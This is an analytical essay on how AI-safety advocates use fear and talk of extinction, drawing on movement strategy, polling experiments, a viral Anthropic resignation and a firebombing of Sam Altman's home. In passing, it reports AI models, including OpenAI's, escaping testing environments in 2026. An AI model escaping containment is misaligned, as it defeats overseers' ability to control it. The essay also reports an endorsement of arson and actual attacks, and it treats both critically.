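Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had predicted something like this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Leicht argues that few people will march over complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on and may end up taking over the movement.

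His main objection is that officials need policy proposals that fit the technology, and the technology keeps changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, would now be asking for something unworkable. A few specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but a mass movement's supporters may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but AI campaigners have no similar measure to show that the risk of extinction is falling.

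Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If politicians know that wealthy donors are building a movement, they may dismiss all public concern as manufactured, including concern that would have existed anyway. He has since clarified that he objects only to organisations building popular engagement as a strategy, not to citizens speaking up.

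All of this is compatible with emotional appeals. Leicht would prefer a set of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material, a highly emotional subject. He wants people who are upset to ask for laws that address their own concerns.

Later events have partly supported him. Eastman (2026) made the expected accusation of astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. In Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale suggests that Chinese "psyops" are behind complaints about AI. But he was debating another conservative and spent most of the argument on the defensive. So far, AI seems to divide the American right at least as much as it divides the parties.

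PauseAI US also now makes requests that are more specific than its slogan. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its volunteers ask politicians for a treaty with China to halt frontier AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. An aide can act on a request to support a particular bill.

### Telling politicians about extinction

If officials dislike talk of extinction as much as insiders fear, ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan should have failed, since it consists largely of telling politicians about the danger of superintelligence and asking them to act. Alfour, who originated the plan, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that many policy experts objected to its subject matter beforehand. He thinks most politicians had never heard of extinction risk, but the experts mistakenly assumed that they needed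 persuading and so guarded their own respectability.

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. In it, they note that leading scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warn that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement includes no call for a pause, and a parliamentarian could sign it without believing that extinction is likely.

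The signatures are good evidence that a politician can hear the word "extinction" and still cooperate. They don't show that opening with extinction works best, because nobody gave a similar group of politicians a briefing that started with jobs or child safety. Signing is also easy for a member who doesn't have to write the law. In March 2026, Transformer wrote that Britain still lacked even the most basic AI regulation.

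Insiders' silence also has a downside. A commenter replying to Elmore describes policy professionals as "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. The commenter worries that if people hide their opinions on the way to power, no one will listen when they finally express them.

### Confrontation and the radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's most confrontational groups have on support for its moderate ones. Confrontational groups can increase that support by drawing attention to the cause and making moderates look reasonable. They can also reduce it by making the public dislike the whole movement.

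Social Change Lab surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group. The Lab also credits Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular, with making home insulation a prominent issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes, though Insulate Britain itself considered its direct action a failure.

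Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals, but he doubts that the public will see AI groups that way. His doubt seems reasonable. Friends of the Earth was a household name long before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas PauseAI dates only from 2023. A stranger could easily confuse it with Stop AI, a group whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law, but when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a threat reportedly from a Stop AI activist, both groups had to put out statements condemning violence.

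The hunger strikes of 2025 carried less risk of this kind because the strikers endangered only themselves. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India took part. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought a company would ignore a one-day event but might respond to someone who came every day and was "actually being annoying". The strikes attracted press coverage, but no one has measured their effect on support for moderate groups, and the climate results can't substitute for that measurement.

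### A resignation with 100 million views

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

Coxon was blunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him insisting that this was "not a marketing stunt" and reports his claim that executives choose words that sound sensible in the press while expressing fear in private, which amounts to an accusation against measured language itself. He was more careful about the companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel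 locked in a race because they trust no rival to be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. His warning was a fear appeal based on an insider's testimony, with some argument about incentives.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike criticized management, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon said that people might die. The difference in wording could explain some of the difference in reach, though probably not most of it. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", yet his post reached only about 1 million views in two days.

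Insider status can't explain the gap either, since Leike and Sharma were insiders too. Coxon did give up more than people first knew. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. But the post already had over 115 million views when that interview appeared.

His colleagues' confirmation is a better candidate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, broadly agreed. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these responses more shocking than the resignation. It was difficult for readers to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee when people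 still working there said he was right.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres, which had turned much of the public against the industry by September. The timing fits, since majority opposition emerged only in February and March, about when Sharma resigned. But someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion about extinction. The summer's escapes from testing environments seem more relevant, and Marks cited them in his post. They can't have prepared everyone, though, because most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

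Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, whether or not it is true. If a few large accounts happen to share a post early, it can reach a large audience while a similar one goes unnoticed. Several things changed between February and September, and we can't tell from one viral post which of them mattered. I put most weight on the confirmation by colleagues, and think luck multiplied its effect.

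Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a Labour MP in Britain proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The post was less useful to ordinary readers. Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Coxon asked AI researchers to consider whether to keep working or demand different conditions, but most people who saw his post don't work at an AI company.

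## Honesty, credibility and backlash

Coxon frightened a great many people, and not everyone who shares his alarm thinks advocates should persuade by fear. Some who don't share it consider all talk of extinction fearmongering. Advocates also have to consider what a very frightened listener might do.

### Dark arts and symmetric weapons

The rationalists' dislike of marketing, which frustrates Sherman, is based on an objection to manipulative persuasion, which they call the "dark arts". LessWrong wiki's *Dark Arts* describes this as getting people to believe things by deception or by exploiting their biases. Fear can work this way, because a frightened person may skip the question of whether a danger is real and go straight to deciding what to do about it.

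Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained the related idea of a symmetric weapon in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He was answering writers who thought facts had failed to persuade people and their side should tell better stories. Alexander replied that anyone can tell stories. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. If the filmmakers are equally good, both films will be convincing whatever the facts are. A side that relies on such methods can win only "by coincidence", because it happened to have the better filmmaker or speaker.

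Alexander thinks reasoned debate is different because, under good conditions, whoever is right can produce better evidence. For that to happen, both people have to want the conversation, respect each other, stick to the subject and accept that they may be wrong, without an audience. He admits that this is slow and reaches few people, and accepts that people should use symmetric weapons when their opponents do, as long as they don't mistake them for a long-term solution.

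One problem for AI campaigners in a contest of symmetric weapons is that the industry has more money. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fundraising network, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The industry can afford far more emotional videos than Sherman can. But Alexander's alternative takes many years to work, and someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years may not have that long.

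It is also hard to sort messages into emotional and technical ones. Alexander himself says that an outburst like "a fascist killed my brother" stands in for a real argument, because the death is evidence of what fascists do. A mother's account of what a chatbot told her son is moving, but a journalist can also check it. Technical presentation can be manipulative too. An older version of the LessWrong wiki's *Dark arts* page lists PowerPoint slides and broadcast advertising as technologies that can stop people from thinking carefully about a message. A list of eminent signatories can have the same effect on someone who never asks why they signed.

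Some rationalists would use the dark arts anyway. *Great product lousy marketing*, a post on LessWrong, compares refusing to use them for true ideas to asking the police to give up their weapons. But the police use weapons against criminals, whereas an advocate would be manipulating the people whose help the cause needs. Those people may stop trusting the advocate if they find out. Roniger's readers trusted the frightening article less even though it involved no trick.

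### Soares's case for courage

Fear can still be honest. In his essay on the virtues of rationality, Yudkowsky tells readers to "seek to feel fully that emotion which fits the facts". When an iron approaches your face, he says, fear is a mistake if the iron is cool, and so is calm if it is hot. A calm tone can therefore mislead too. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, but tells a senator that the subject deserves further study, gives the senator a false idea of what the researcher thinks.

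Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accuses many people in his own field of doing this, especially those who work on policy. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

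Soares thinks people can tell when an advocate is holding something back. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He thinks that because they weren't, politicians saw the bill as an attempt to tie up an ordinary young industry, since people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. One of the drafters instead concluded from the governor's veto that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views.

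The reception of his book with Yudkowsky is better evidence. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and praising a book is much easier than voting for a law.

Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message rather than its tone. A speaker can name the danger while politely telling a senator that they needn't agree. His test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", which he explicitly distinguishes from causing as much concern as possible. His argument therefore supports mentioning extinction but gives no special support to Sherman's style. It also counts against Sherman's more recent advice to "take side roads" by reaching people through their worries about children and data centres. A campaigner who does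 this should at least go on to name the main danger, as Sherman did with Schlossberg.

In the comments under Soares's post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed of their views. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. They also lose an easy opportunity to ask why the speaker believes it. Shlegeris credited Washington's new openness almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive as early as the summer of 2023.

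Another commenter argued that a bold statement can misrepresent what an advocate believes. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% rather than 90% may think that a badly designed campaign to stop AI could make things worse. That person would be misleading people by announcing that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. If every advocate were frank, some would sound quite moderate.

### Testing one of Sherman's lines

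A reasonable test for a frightening message is whether the speaker would still endorse it if the listener knew all the evidence, including the uncertainty. A manipulative message fails this test because it persuades only while the listener doesn't know some of that evidence.

Sherman told Transformer in 2026 that we are building systems we don't know how to control or understand, and "that the experts say can kill everybody. Why would we do that?" His claim about control is a fair summary of an unsolved problem, and it became easier to defend after OpenAI's models escaped a few months later. Saying we don't know how to understand these systems is a little strong, since researchers can explain some of what happens inside a model.

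The weakest words are "the experts". Many leading researchers think AI could kill everybody, but others of similar standing dismiss the idea, and a listener who came across them later could feel misled. "Many experts" would be accurate and almost as frightening. A well-informed listener could also answer the question at the end by mentioning medical research, for example, or the fear that a rival will go ahead anyway. Sherman would presumably say that neither justifies the risk, which is a defensible position, so he could endorse the line in front of an informed audience if he changed "the" to "many".

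The test identifies people who are hiding something, but a sincere speaker who has misjudged the evidence will pass it. It applies equally to reassurance. If Coxon is right that executives hide their fear from the press, those executives fail the test even when they sound calm.

### The AI ethics critique

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems, such as biased decisions and poor working conditions, often object to discussing extinction at all. Two of the best known, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, titled their 2023 *Scientific American* essay "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted at length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens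 arguments for regulating the industry". A critic in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning about a hypothetical threat costs companies less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thinks using the word "fearmongering" is close to reckless. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the shuttle exploded the next day. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats even that as a crude upper limit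 on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

This is a convincing reason to investigate the risk and regulate AI, but a weaker reason to frighten people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction could justify an expensive safety programme without justifying telling parents that their children are going to die. Price adds that experts' probability estimates for AI are far from tiny. Soares would want advocates to lead with that point, because he thinks they do damage when they believe the danger is substantial but argue that even a very small chance would matter.

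The complaint that warnings help AI companies has some historical support. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, and Transformer notes that it also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom is a philosopher and the book is measured and dense, so a technical framing didn't prevent this effect. But the complaint doesn't describe the motives of PauseAI or MIRI, which want governments to stop the companies' most important work, or of Coxon, who left before his shares vested. Their warnings could still impress investors, whatever they intend.

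### Does extinction distract from present-day harms?

The claim about distraction is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

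The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe no matter which headlines they had read.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In their third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The margin of error there works out at roughly 0.3 points, so a real drop of much more than 0.2 seems unlikely.

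This is good evidence that people who read about extinction don't stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But much of the critics' complaint is about institutions. Even if people can worry about both, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The Brookings Institution, which Transformer quotes, complains, for example, that AI safety discussion often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised people. A survey of individuals can't settle whether that is true. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines rather than to years of coverage, and they didn't examine whether talk of extinction attracts investment.

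### Sherman's dismissal from CAIS

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman to make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation", but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced from his podcast in which he said that burning down AI labs around the country would be the "proper reaction" to the race to build AI. CAIS distanced itself from such language, which it considered contrary to its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once people find out their lives are at risk, the reasonable reaction is to shut AI down.

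Some people in AI safety thought CAIS had capitulated by dismissing Sherman. They believed he was describing how the public would react if it understood the danger, and that dismissing him made his critics look right and showed opponents that an embarrassing compilation of clips is enough to get someone removed. Others thought the dismissal was prudent, because CAIS needs politicians to trust it and a director of public engagement speaks for the whole organisation. The director's audience also includes people who are unwell or already inclined to violence.

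The prudent reading seems stronger, mainly because calling arson the "proper" reaction does more than predict it. The remark was very probably legal, since American law punishes incitement only when the speaker intends to cause lawless action that is imminent and likely. But an employer can reasonably expect more than legality. CAIS is easier to criticise for hiring Sherman. It wanted him because of his podcast, which was public, so it could have listened to more of the podcast before hiring him.

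CAIS kept trying to reach the public. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications strategist and former Robinhood and Meta executive, as head of public engagement. Her job is to turn safety research into narratives that "reach and move audiences beyond the technical community" (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 am on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over a couple of years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people for shooting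 at the house. They reportedly had no connection to the first man, and police released them while the investigation continued.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Many people outside the AI safety world were delighted, and some joked about it on Instagram under their full names. People had reacted similarly when a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, a killing that had nothing to do with AI. Some of the hostility to Altman evidently doesn't come from warnings about extinction.

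The warnings may still have contributed. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may see burning down its headquarters as the lesser evil. This reasoning depends on the belief, not on the tone of the argument behind it, so a calm technical argument that extinction is nearly certain could lead to violence just as one of Sherman's monologues could. Softer language alone wouldn't remove the risk, although advocates lose nothing by leaving out talk of burning buildings.

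Transformer offers the climate movement as a counterexample. Activists have described climate change as an existential threat for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, whereas AI advocates often describe a sudden catastrophe within a few years, caused by a small number of well-known people.

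One attack can't settle whether warnings about AI risk lead to violence. If the allegations are true, a person preoccupied with extinction risk turned to violence, but he might have done so anyway, since a young man looking for a cause could have found another. Surveys and experiments wouldn't help much either. If a warning reached 100 million people and led one of them to attack somebody, the effect would be too small to detect, even though the victim might die.

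PauseAI (2026) argues that frightened people look for ways to act, and that organised protest and lobbying give them a peaceful one. This is plausible, and it gives advocates who use fear a particular duty to tell people what they can do. The suspect is a difficult case for this argument because he had apparently already found PauseAI. But if PauseAI has prevented other attacks, they would not have made the news.
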